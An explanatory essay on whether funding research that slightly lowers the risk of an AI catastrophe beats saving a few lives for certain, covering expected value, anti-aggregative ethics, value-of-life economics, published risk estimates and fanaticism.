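# Small reductions in the risk of AI catastrophe: expected value and the ethics of not summing risks across people

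## The one-in-a-million case and the terms needed to discuss it

Some AI safety work aims to prevent disasters that are very unlikely but would kill an enormous number of people. A donor who funds this work slightly reduces the probability of such a disaster, which lowers the risk to each person by the same small amount. Moral philosophers disagree about how much that is worth when the same money could save a few people who will otherwise die. The disagreement is partly about probability and partly about the older ethical question of whether small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a large benefit to one.

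In *Longtermism and aggregation*, the philosopher Emma Curran (2025) gives an example that raises both questions, which she calls Catastrophic Risk. Arthur, a philanthropist, has enough money for one of two projects. He can pay for a medical procedure for ten patients who have exhausted every other treatment. They will certainly die without it and almost certainly live with it. Or he can fund AI security research. His advisers tell him that a country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk, within their lifetimes, of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and that his donation would halve this risk to five in ten million.

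The research saves about 40 more lives in expectation than the treatment. A one-in-a-million risk of death for 100 million people amounts to 100 expected deaths. The research lowers the risk to five in ten million, or 50 expected deaths, which saves 50 lives. The treatment saves ten, or very slightly fewer because the procedure could fail.

If Arthur has to justify his choice to each person separately, he should probably treat the ten patients. Each patient will die unless he pays for her treatment, while the research would only cut each member of the public's chance of dying in this particular way from one in a million to one in two million. Each patient therefore has roughly two million times as much at stake as each member of the public, and it is hard to see how Arthur could justify funding the research to the patients.

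Curran first presented the case in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022), a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The 2025 article in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* repeats it almost word for word. Curran uses the case to represent the projects that interest longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Nobody can steer events a thousand years from now with much confidence, so a project meant to help the people living then will usually change each person's prospects very little, though there may be a great many of them. Curran cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whose very conservative estimate is that at least 100 trillion people are still to come. Arthur's country of 100 million represents this population on a smaller scale, except that its people are already alive.

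Curran describes the numbers in this case as "obviously contrived". They are not an estimate of the real risk from AI, and published estimates of that risk are separate.

### Reading the probabilities

Risks this small are hard to picture, and writing out the zeros doesn't help much. An easier unit is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. *Understanding uncertainty* (Spiegelhalter and Pearson, 2010) traces it to a suggestion Ronald Howard made in the 1970s. Here are the figures from Arthur's case in several notations.

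| | Decimal | Percentage | One in N | Micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each citizen's risk without the research | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Each citizen's risk with the research | 0.0000005 | 0.00005% | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0.5 |
| Reduction in each citizen's risk | 0.0000005 | 0.00005% | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0.5 |
| Reduction in each patient's risk with treatment | almost 1 | almost 100% | almost 1 in 1 | almost 1,000,000 |

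Arthur's donation pays for a reduction in risk, which is easy to confuse with the risk that remains. The two are equal here only because the research halves the risk. If the research instead lowered the risk from one in a million to nine in ten million, the reduction would be only one in ten million.

Spiegelhalter and Pearson note that 18,000 people in England and Wales died from accidents, murders, suicides and other external causes in 2008. In a population of 54 million, that is about one micromort per person per day. They put a general anaesthetic, excluding the operation itself, at ten micromorts. At the 2024 death rates in the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025), travelling about nine miles by motorcycle or 38 miles on foot carries a risk of one micromort. The research would therefore spare Arthur, like every other citizen, the average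 risk of riding a motorcycle for a little over four miles.

These are population averages, and a figure in micromorts is not very informative without a unit of exposure, such as a day or a journey. For the citizens in Arthur's case, the exposure is a whole lifetime. Someone who lives for 30,000 days at a micromort a day accumulates around 30,000 micromorts from external causes. The AI catastrophe adds one micromort, and the research removes half of it.

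Spiegelhalter and Pearson also describe a one-in-a-million risk as an imaginary game of Russian roulette with twenty coins. Someone throws all twenty, and the player dies only if every coin lands heads. Adding a twenty-first coin halves the risk.

### The best outcome and the right choice

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a rescue boat has a one-in-four chance of reaching twenty stranded sailors and will otherwise reach none, its expected value is a quarter of twenty, or five lives, though no voyage can end with five sailors saved. A second boat that was certain to reach four other sailors would have a lower expected value. Expected deaths are the number of people at risk multiplied by each person's probability of dying, and the result may also be a number of deaths that could not actually occur.

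Someone who ranks options by expected value will judge the research better than the treatment, but whether Arthur ought to fund it is a further question. Philosophers call a question axiological if it is about how good an outcome is, and deontic if it is about what a person must or may do. Curran illustrates the difference with a case called Late Train. A driverless train is heading for an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can pull a lever to stop it, but this will make all the passengers somewhat late. With enough passengers, the combined inconvenience might be a worse outcome than one death. Most people would still think it wrong not to pull the lever, however many passengers there are.

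Curran grants, for the sake of argument, that long-term projects usually bring about more good in expectation than the alternatives, but she disputes what follows for action. She sets aside the reply that no amount of lateness is ever worse than a death, which is a claim about outcomes. She argues that if one may not add up different people's claims, Arthur is obliged to treat the ten, and so may not fund the research. Someone who disagrees could hold that he is permitted to fund it, or that he is required to.

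### Claims, and whether to add them

A person has a claim on an option if she would fare better under it than under an alternative. Suppose a doctor has one dose of antivenom and two patients with snakebites. Without the dose, one will die and the other will lose a finger. Both have a claim to the dose, and their claims compete because the doctor cannot satisfy both. The dying patient's claim is stronger because she has more to lose. Someone who only has a cold has no claim, because her cold will be the same whoever gets the dose. Curran mostly writes of "complaints" instead. A person with a claim on one option has a complaint against the alternative that would leave her worse off.

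Aggregation means adding the claims of different people, so that many weak claims can together outweigh a strong one. Moral theories take three positions on it, and two of Curran's cases are enough to tell them apart. The first is Late Train, and the second is a choice between saving ten people from quadriplegia and saving one person from death.

- On a fully aggregative view, all claims go into the sum. Ten claims against quadriplegia can outweigh one claim against death, and so can the passengers' claims against being late, provided there are enough passengers.
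- On a non-aggregative view, nobody's claim ever joins anybody else's. The decision-maker compares claims in pairs and generally sides with whoever has the strongest. The man on the track wins, and so does the one person facing death, whose claim is stronger than that of any of the ten facing quadriplegia.
- On a partially aggregative view, weaker claims count together only if each of them is strong enough to be *relevant* to the strongest competing claim. Quadriplegia is bad enough to be relevant to death, so the ten can win. Being late for work isn't, so the man on the track is safe from any number of passengers.

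Non-aggregative and partially aggregative views are together called anti-aggregative. Their defenders appeal to cases like Late Train and to broader principles, such as the idea that no single person suffers the total of many people's small losses. For Arthur, much depends on whether half a micromort is more like quadriplegia or more like being late.

### Ex ante and ex post

So far each person's claim has rested on what will happen to her. Under risk nobody knows that, and there are two main ways to work out what claims people have. Judging an option ex ante means looking at each identified person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Judging it ex post means looking at the claims of those who would be harmed in the possible outcomes, whoever they turn out to be.

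Curran illustrates the difference with a case adapted from the bioethicist Norman Daniels, which she leaves out of the 2025 article. There are five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five to live. Caspar, Donald, Elizabeth, Frances and Gerald are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and nobody can tell which. One dose each would protect all five people.

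Ex ante, Bernard has by far the strongest claim. He faces near-certain death without the medicine, while Caspar and the other four each face a one-in-five risk. A non-aggregative view would therefore give Bernard the doses. Ex post, the choice looks like a tie, because one person dies whether Bernard or the five go without. From this perspective, it does not matter that Arthur, who is handing out the medicine, cannot yet tell which of the five would die.

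Curran distinguishes ex ante from ex post claims by how they identify people. Ex ante claims belong to people under descriptions such as "Caspar", which refers to the same man whatever happens. Ex post claims belong to people under descriptions such as "the person who would die without the vaccine", which might refer to Caspar or to Gerald, depending on what happens.

The name "ex post" misleadingly suggests a judgement made after the event. In the comments on *Summary*, a plain-language digest of the working paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked why probabilities should enter an ex post judgement when, in the end, either 100 million people die or nobody does. The answer in the thread was that Arthur needs guidance before he knows which will happen. An ex post judgement is therefore still made in advance and still takes probability into account. Curran discounts each claim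 according to how much the intervention changes the chance of the harm. If there were only a 60 per cent chance that one of the five would fall ill, the claim of "the person who would die" would have 60 per cent of the strength of a claim against certain death.

### Independent and shared risk

Each of the five people in Bernard's rival group has a one-in-five chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is one. But the same individual risks can produce different patterns of death. In the original case, exactly one person dies. If the five instead face independent risks, which strike each person separately, there is a 33 per cent chance that nobody dies, a 41 per cent chance that one person does, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. Or they might face a shared risk, which strikes everyone or no one. For example, all five may have eaten from a dish that has a one-in-five chance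 of being poisonous. Then there is an 80 per cent chance of no deaths and a 20 per cent chance of five.

Expected deaths are the same in all three versions, and so is each person's ex ante claim, but the ex post claims differ. For the independent version, Curran counts five, one for each death that might occur, and discounts each by a different amount. The first has about 67 per cent of full strength, the chance that at least one person dies. The second has 26 per cent, the chance that at least two die, and the third has 6 per cent. The last two have less than 1 per cent each. For the shared version, there are five claims at 20 per cent each. Both sets add up to one full claim against death, but if claims may not be added, it matters a good deal whether the strongest is at 67 per cent or 20 per cent.

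The contrast is starker in a large population. Suppose each of the 100 million citizens tosses their own twenty coins. Around 100 of them will get all heads and die, and the number of deaths will almost certainly be between 60 and 140. If everyone tosses a twenty-first coin, only around 50 will die. When the risks are independent like this, Arthur can be practically sure that his donation saves dozens of people, though he will never learn who they are.

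The catastrophe in Curran's main case is a shared risk, like a single throw of twenty coins on behalf of the whole country. There is about a one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies, and otherwise nobody does, so it is impossible for just 100 people to die, or 50. Arthur's donation gives a one-in-two-million chance of saving 100 million people, and in his case "50 lives in expectation" means only that.

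## How expected value scores a small reduction in risk

Arthur's 50 expected lives are the number of people at risk multiplied by the reduction in each person's risk. If an intervention lowers the risk of death from *p* to *q* for each of *N* people, it averts *N* × (*p* − *q*) expected deaths, whether the risks are independent or shared.

The number of expected deaths averted depends on the absolute reduction in risk. In a country of 100 million, lowering a risk from one in a million to five in ten million averts 50 expected deaths. Lowering it from 1 per cent to 0.99995 per cent also averts 50, even though the first change halves the risk and the second removes only one part in twenty thousand of it. The baseline risk limits how many expected deaths can be averted, to 100 if it is one in a million and to a million if it is 1 per cent.

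The treatment is almost certain to save ten people. The research saves more people in expectation if *N* times the reduction is more than ten, so the break-even reduction is 10/*N*. The table gives the results for Arthur's country and for a catastrophe that would kill all 8.3 billion people in the world.

| Reduction in each person's risk | Expected lives saved, country of 100 million | Expected lives saved, world |
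|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 2 million) | 50 | 4,150 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) | 10 (break-even) | 830 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million) | 1 | 83 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ (about 1 in 830 million) | 0.12 | 10 (break-even) |
| 1 × 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) | 0.1 | 8.3 |

If Arthur's donation protects only the country, the research saves five times as many expected lives as treating the patients. If his advisers have overestimated the donation's effect tenfold, it saves five expected lives and he should treat the patients. If the donation protects the whole world, the research would still save more expected lives than treatment even if they had overestimated its effect by a factor of 400. Counting future generations would make a much smaller reduction in risk enough to match treatment.

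The advisers may well be unsure how much the research will achieve, or whether it will help at all. Expected value deals with this by averaging. Suppose they think there is a 60 per cent chance that the research lowers the risk by five in ten million and a 40 per cent chance that it backfires and raises the risk by the same amount. The average reduction is then one in ten million, and the two options tie. So a fairly modest worry about backfiring is enough to remove the research's advantage.

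These calculations count lives rather than years of life. If the ten patients are old and would gain ten years each, while the average citizen has forty years left, the research saves 2,000 expected years, compared with 100 for the patients. The ratio in favor of the research rises from five to one to twenty to one.

### Putting money on a small reduction

Arthur can ignore cost because both of his options cost the same. A government deciding whether to fund the research at all has to weigh the benefit against the cost, usually by using the value of a statistical life. This is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one expected life saved. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

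Economists estimate what people would pay by asking them or by watching what they do. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that US agencies rely mainly on the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The figures from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services were both slightly above $12 million.

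The economist Charles Jones uses $10 million for the value of a statistical life. At that figure, a reduction in risk of five in ten million is worth $5 to each citizen and $500 million to a country of 100 million people. The break-even reduction of one in ten million is worth $1 to each citizen and $100 million in total. With the Department of Transportation's range, the $5 becomes $3.50 to $8.25.

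The $10 million is a rate for small changes in risk, not a price at which anyone would agree to be killed. It gets less reliable for changes larger or smaller than those economists have studied, which are often around 1 in 10,000, or 200 times the reduction Arthur can offer. Valuing half a micromort at $5 assumes that the amount people will pay shrinks exactly in proportion to the risk. At the other extreme, a patient facing certain death might give everything she owns for the treatment, so the amount would depend on her wealth.

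An official who applies a value of $10 million per life to both of Arthur's options gets $500 million for the research and $100 million for the treatment, the same five-to-one ratio as before. Someone who refuses to add up people's claims would instead compare the research's benefit to one citizen, who would value it at $5, with the treatment's benefit to one patient, whose life it would save.

### How large are the real risks and reductions?

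Arthur's one-in-a-million baseline is far below almost every published estimate of the risk from advanced AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the exact question, and their mean was above 10 per cent. Shulman and Thornley cite an earlier survey, from 2022, in which the median estimate for human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 per cent. People could survive disempowerment, so these figures are not quite probabilities of everyone dying.

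Forecasters tend to give lower numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent on average, with AI contributing about three percentage points. It lists 0.38 per cent for "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Among well-known AI researchers, it lists above 95 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, 50 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton and below 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun. These figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, and the people on it were not all answering the same question.

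The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is still 3,800 times Arthur's baseline. Of these estimates, only LeCun's is consistent with a risk as low as one in a million.

None of them is a measurement. Shulman and Thornley point out that researchers in a previous survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed only slightly. Metaculus users have little incentive to predict extinction, since nobody would be around to award them the points. Growiec and Prettner also show how easily a substantial number can come out of having no idea. They split the probability of doom into four parts: the chance *p*₁ that "transformative" AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people; the chance *p*₂ that it then takes over the main decisions; the chance *p*₃ that its goals are wrong from the start; and the chance *p*₄ that its goals start out right but go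 wrong later and nobody can correct them. The total is

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If someone who knows nothing gives each part a probability of 50 per cent, the total is 19 per cent, close to the 20 per cent listed for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

Arthur's calculation, though, depends less on the size of the risk than on how far a given sum of money would lower it, and there is much less evidence about that. Shulman and Thornley offer one of the few explicit estimates. They propose a ten-year package for the US government that includes vaccines and protective equipment against pandemics, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of such a catastrophe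 over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

The 0.1-point figure is their own judgement. To make it plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that differ in whatever we are uncertain about in ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the thought experiment only restates the probability. The estimate also combines three dangers, and they don't say how much of the reduction would come from AI safety and governance, which account for at most $10 billion of the costs they itemise.

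If $400 billion of spending reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and the effect is proportional to the spending, then Arthur's reduction of five in ten million costs about $200 million. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, which would lower the cost to $40 million. They also expect steeply diminishing returns, so the first few million dollars should reduce the risk by more per dollar than these figures imply, if they go to the right projects.

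### What the economic models recommend

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Together, these give a 17 per cent chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85 per cent in a decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion people out of fewer than nine billion, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

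In Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis, lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valued at $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Government analysts discount future benefits, so Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that, $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. Both figures exceed the $400 billion cost.

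These assumptions are deliberately cautious. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over twenty times the cost.

One can also work backwards to see how much smaller the reduction in risk could be before the package stopped being worth its cost. On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, which means preventing a catastrophe in one world out of 1,600. With the higher value of life and the lower discount rate, it breaks even at one in 4,000. Someone who thinks a decade of government programmes would probably prevent a catastrophe in only one world out of 100,000 should reject the package, and no data exist that would settle the disagreement.

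Jones asks how much of its income a society should spend to make AI safer. In his model a representative citizen divides her income between consumption and safety for a period of ten years, at the end of which an AI catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't. If she spends *x* on safety, the risk is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α governs how quickly money removes it. Jones assumes a baseline risk of 1 per cent, half of which is removable. Spending a year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones also values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations in this baseline.

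On these assumptions, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the best level of spending falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP. Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the main inputs at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP across all the runs. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of them and zero in the other third.

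These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate them. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years' income, or about $134,000 a person at the US average of $85,000. The money lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. By the ordinary standard of cost-benefit analysis, the programme therefore costs four times what it is worth. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as if they were one.

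Jones also gives a simpler argument that doesn't have this problem. Americans should each be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, which, spread over ten to twenty years, is 5 to 10 per cent of their annual income. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and how much a society should spend depends on how much of the risk the spending removes.

Jones's baseline implies that the first 0.1 percentage points of risk reduction would cost the United States about $9 trillion. Shulman and Thornley put the cost at $400 billion at most, less than a twentieth as much. Their estimate covers a wider range of dangers, and Jones doesn't claim to have evidence for his figure, which is why he varies it so much. Still, the difference in assumed cost could explain most of the disagreement about whether the spending is worthwhile.

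Jones finds that the best amount to spend is zero if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent and everything else stays the same. Arthur's baseline is a thousand times lower than that, so a society in this model would spend nothing to reduce it. That doesn't count against Arthur's donation, because a citizen in the model still values each micromort as much as before. The difference is that with so little risk to remove, a year's GDP buys a reduction of only a quarter of a micromort, while Arthur gets twice that reduction for the price of ten operations.

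Growiec and Prettner ask a different question, which is how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for the wealth that transformative AI might bring. They assume 1.75 per cent growth without an AI takeover, and in their main example AI raises this to 30 per cent. A lot depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner accepts at most a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction. (One passage of the paper prints 0.0028 per cent, but the table and the later discussion agree on the higher figure.)

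With a coefficient of 1, the planner would accept a 45 per cent chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, the limit is about 12 in a million, or two in a million if the planner is also very patient, with a discount rate of 0.2 per cent. Above a coefficient of 1, consumption can only make life so good, so riches beyond a certain point can't compensate for a risk of losing everything. At the cautious end of this range, even Arthur's one in a million is nearly enough reason to forgo the technology. But the acceptable risk varies so much with the assumed coefficient that a donor can learn more from these results about the assumption than about the risk.

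In another set of calculations, Growiec and Prettner take AI takeover as given and ask what share of consumption the planner would give up, every year for ever, to make it safe. They use a coefficient of 1 throughout, which keeps the answers low. Several of these runs involve small risks:

- With a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 per cent chance of extinction fifty years later, the planner gives up 25 per cent of consumption in the main example and at least 12 per cent for every combination of growth and discount rates. Growiec and Prettner present this as a test of LeCun's very low estimate. However, their illustration of his estimate gets below 0.01 per cent mainly by giving a takeover only a 1-in-200 chance of happening, and this run begins after the takeover.
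- In a run where the annual risk rises with consumption towards a ceiling of one in a million, the planner gives up about 1 per cent. The printed results fit the paper's own formula only if the ceiling is one in 100,000. At one in a million, the formula gives about 0.1 per cent.

The closest match to Arthur's baseline is a single one-in-a-million risk at the moment of takeover. Under the same formula, the planner would give up about 0.002 per cent of consumption a year to remove that risk, or roughly a dollar of the average American's $56,000.

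Both models describe society as if it were one person who gives up some consumption to become safer. They may be a good guide to how much people should pay for their own protection, but they don't include anyone who has to die so that others can be slightly safer, as Arthur's ten patients would.

### Why multiply at all?

The most familiar reason for using expected value is that it gives better results in the long run. An insurer that sells a million similar policies can be fairly sure that the average payout will be close to the expected one. If Arthur faced a long series of independent choices, he would almost certainly save more people overall by always funding the option with the higher expected value.

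However, the series would have to be very long, because his donation has a one-in-two-million chance of making any difference. If 1,000 donors in 1,000 separate countries faced the same choice and all funded the research, the chance that even one of them would prevent a catastrophe would be about 0.05 per cent. It would take nearly 1.4 million such donors to raise the chance to a half. If they all paid for treatment instead, they would save about 14 million patients. The research would save 69 million people in expectation, but there would be an even chance that it saved nobody.

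There are far fewer than 1.4 million countries, and a catastrophe that killed everybody could happen only once, with no later rounds in which the losses and gains could even out. The long-run argument therefore gives Arthur very little reason to multiply. Whether he may ignore a chance as small as his is a separate question.

A better argument starts from consistency. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions must rank them by the expected value of some measure, which economists call utility. One condition is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is independence. For example, if A is at least as good as B, then a 10 per cent chance of A, with C otherwise, must be at least as good as a 10 per cent chance of B, with C otherwise. These conditions apply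 to a single choice as well as to repeated ones.

But these conditions don't require utility to rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. Arthur could meet all of them and still think that saving 100 million people is only a million times as good as saving ten. He would then value a one-in-two-million chance of saving the 100 million at half as much as saving ten for certain, and would treat the patients. To compare the options as 50 expected lives against 10 certain ones, he needs a reason to count each additional life equally.

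The economist John Harsanyi supplied one in 1955. His aggregation theorem applies to a fixed group of people and has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between risky prospects meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so that her utility measures how good a prospect is for her.
- The social ranking of prospects, which is meant to take everybody into account, meets the same conditions.
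- If two prospects are equally good for every single person, they are equally good socially. This is a version of the Pareto principle.

The social value of a prospect is therefore a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. This result is rather surprising, because none of the premises involves adding one person's welfare to another's.

By the Pareto premise, social value can depend only on how well each person does. If a fair coin decides between two prospects, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between her utilities for the two prospects, because she meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The social value of the toss must be halfway between the two social values for the same reason. So whenever everyone's utility moves halfway from one level to another, social value also moves halfway, and the same holds for any other fraction. Only a weighted sum of people's utilities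 has this property, so social value must be such a sum.

The weights can still be any numbers. They must all be positive if we accept a slightly stronger Pareto principle, on which a prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall. Making them equal requires the further assumptions that everyone matters equally and that different people's utilities can be compared on a common scale. If each life saved then adds the same amount on that scale, Arthur's research beats the treatment by 50 to 10, even though the research is a one-off gamble that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

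Curran could accept every premise of the theorem if the social ranking is only about which prospects are better. She already grants that the research does more good in expectation, but denies that Arthur may therefore fund it. The theorem conflicts with her view only if the ranking is about what he ought to choose. An anti-aggregationist would then have to reject a premise, and which one depends on how she judges claims under risk.

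Suppose first that the anti-aggregationist judges risky options ex ante and always sides with whoever has the worst prospects. A doctor has one dose of a drug and two equally ill patients, Ann and Beth, who will each die without it. Giving the dose to Ann is as good as giving it to Beth. The independence condition then implies that tossing a coin for it is exactly as good as either. But the coin toss gives each woman a 50 per cent chance of getting the dose, whereas giving it to Ann leaves Beth with none. The anti-aggregationist will therefore prefer the coin toss, and so will many people who don't object to aggregation but care about fairness. The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case against Harsanyi in 1967 to challenge the second premise, that the social ranking meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

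An anti-aggregationist who judges claims ex post is more likely to give up the Pareto premise. Even if a policy improves everyone's prospects, she may object that it is certain to leave somebody very badly off, though nobody yet knows who. Each person would choose the policy for herself, so the anti-aggregationist has to explain why their agreement isn't enough to justify it.

Partially aggregative views can rank options in a cycle even when no risk is involved. Saving enough people from quadriplegia may outweigh saving one person from death, and saving a much larger number from a broken wrist may outweigh saving those people from quadriplegia. Yet no number of broken wrists outweighs the one life, because a broken wrist is not relevant to death. No measure of social value can reproduce these pairwise verdicts, because saving the one life would need a score both lower and higher than preventing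 the broken wrists.

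## Whether very small probabilities can be known, and whether they may be ignored

Arthur's choice depends on two figures his advisers calculated, one in a million and five in ten million. People make mistakes when they calculate risks, and when the figures are this small, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the figures.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that her argument is sound. If *c* is the calculated risk, *e* is the chance that the argument is flawed, and *f* is the risk if it is flawed, the overall risk is

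(1 − *e*)*c* + *ef*.

Suppose the advisers' argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a million to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes a thousandth of a thousandth, which is also one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about two in a million, double the calculated figure. Ord and colleagues use an example that starts from one in a billion. With the same chance of a flaw and the same risk if there is one, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

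A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time.

Physicists also seem to make mistakes when they estimate very small risks. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, they calculated that its chance of producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about thirty steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival so far as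 evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion. For a later collider, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), though it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of an argument.

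In general, an unsound argument can overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but when the calculated risk is nearly zero, the true figure can't be much lower. The correction also makes little difference unless the calculated risk is tiny. It doubles Arthur's estimate of one in a million but would hardly change an estimate of 5 per cent.

Small probabilities can still be known. Lottery organisers, for example, can calculate them by counting the tickets. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, says that astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike with good confidence, whereas nobody has precise probabilities for the risks from artificial intelligence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch without any large statistical trials to draw on. If doing nothing is one of the options, people have to decide using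 whatever rough expert judgement they can get. Arthur therefore has good reason to use his advisers' figures, but not to assume they are accurate to within half a micromort.

### Errors in the difference

Arthur is paying for the difference between two risks, and errors could make the estimate of that difference too high or too low. The difference depends heavily on what the research would do in the unlikely event that the advisers' argument is flawed and the real risk is one in a thousand.

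| Effect of the research if the argument is flawed | Overall reduction in risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk, to 0.5 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 100 |
| None: the risk stays at 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 in a million | 50 |
| Raises the risk to 1.4 in 1,000 | 0.1 in a million | 10 |
| Raises the risk to 1.5 in 1,000 | about zero | about zero |

If the research has no effect in the flawed case, it lowers the overall risk by a quarter rather than a half, from about two in a million to 1.5 in a million, but it saves the same 50 lives. If the research backfires, perhaps by making a dangerous system look safe enough to release, a fairly small increase in risk would cancel its advantage over treating the patients. In the earlier example, cancelling that advantage required a 40 per cent chance of backfiring. Here a chance of one in a thousand is enough, because the flawed case contains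 a thousand times as much risk for the research to make worse.

The advisers therefore need a reason to think the research would help even if they are wrong about the size of the risk, and calculating the one-in-a-million figure more carefully won't give them that. Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a risk estimate with independent arguments, since these are unlikely to all fail together. The same advice applies to the claim that the research helps.

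Ord and colleagues also consider whether their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Arthur needs evidence that such possibilities don't cancel out in the case of the research.

### Fanaticism

Suppose the advisers are right that Arthur's donation has a one-in-two-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Some philosophers think that nobody should give up a sure good for so small a chance. They mainly argue against a principle called fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* large enough that getting *V* with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v*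 for certain.

Maximising expected value implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, because a probability ε of any value *V* greater than *v*/ε has a higher expected value than a certain *v*. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund research that might, in the very distant future, allow infinitely many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

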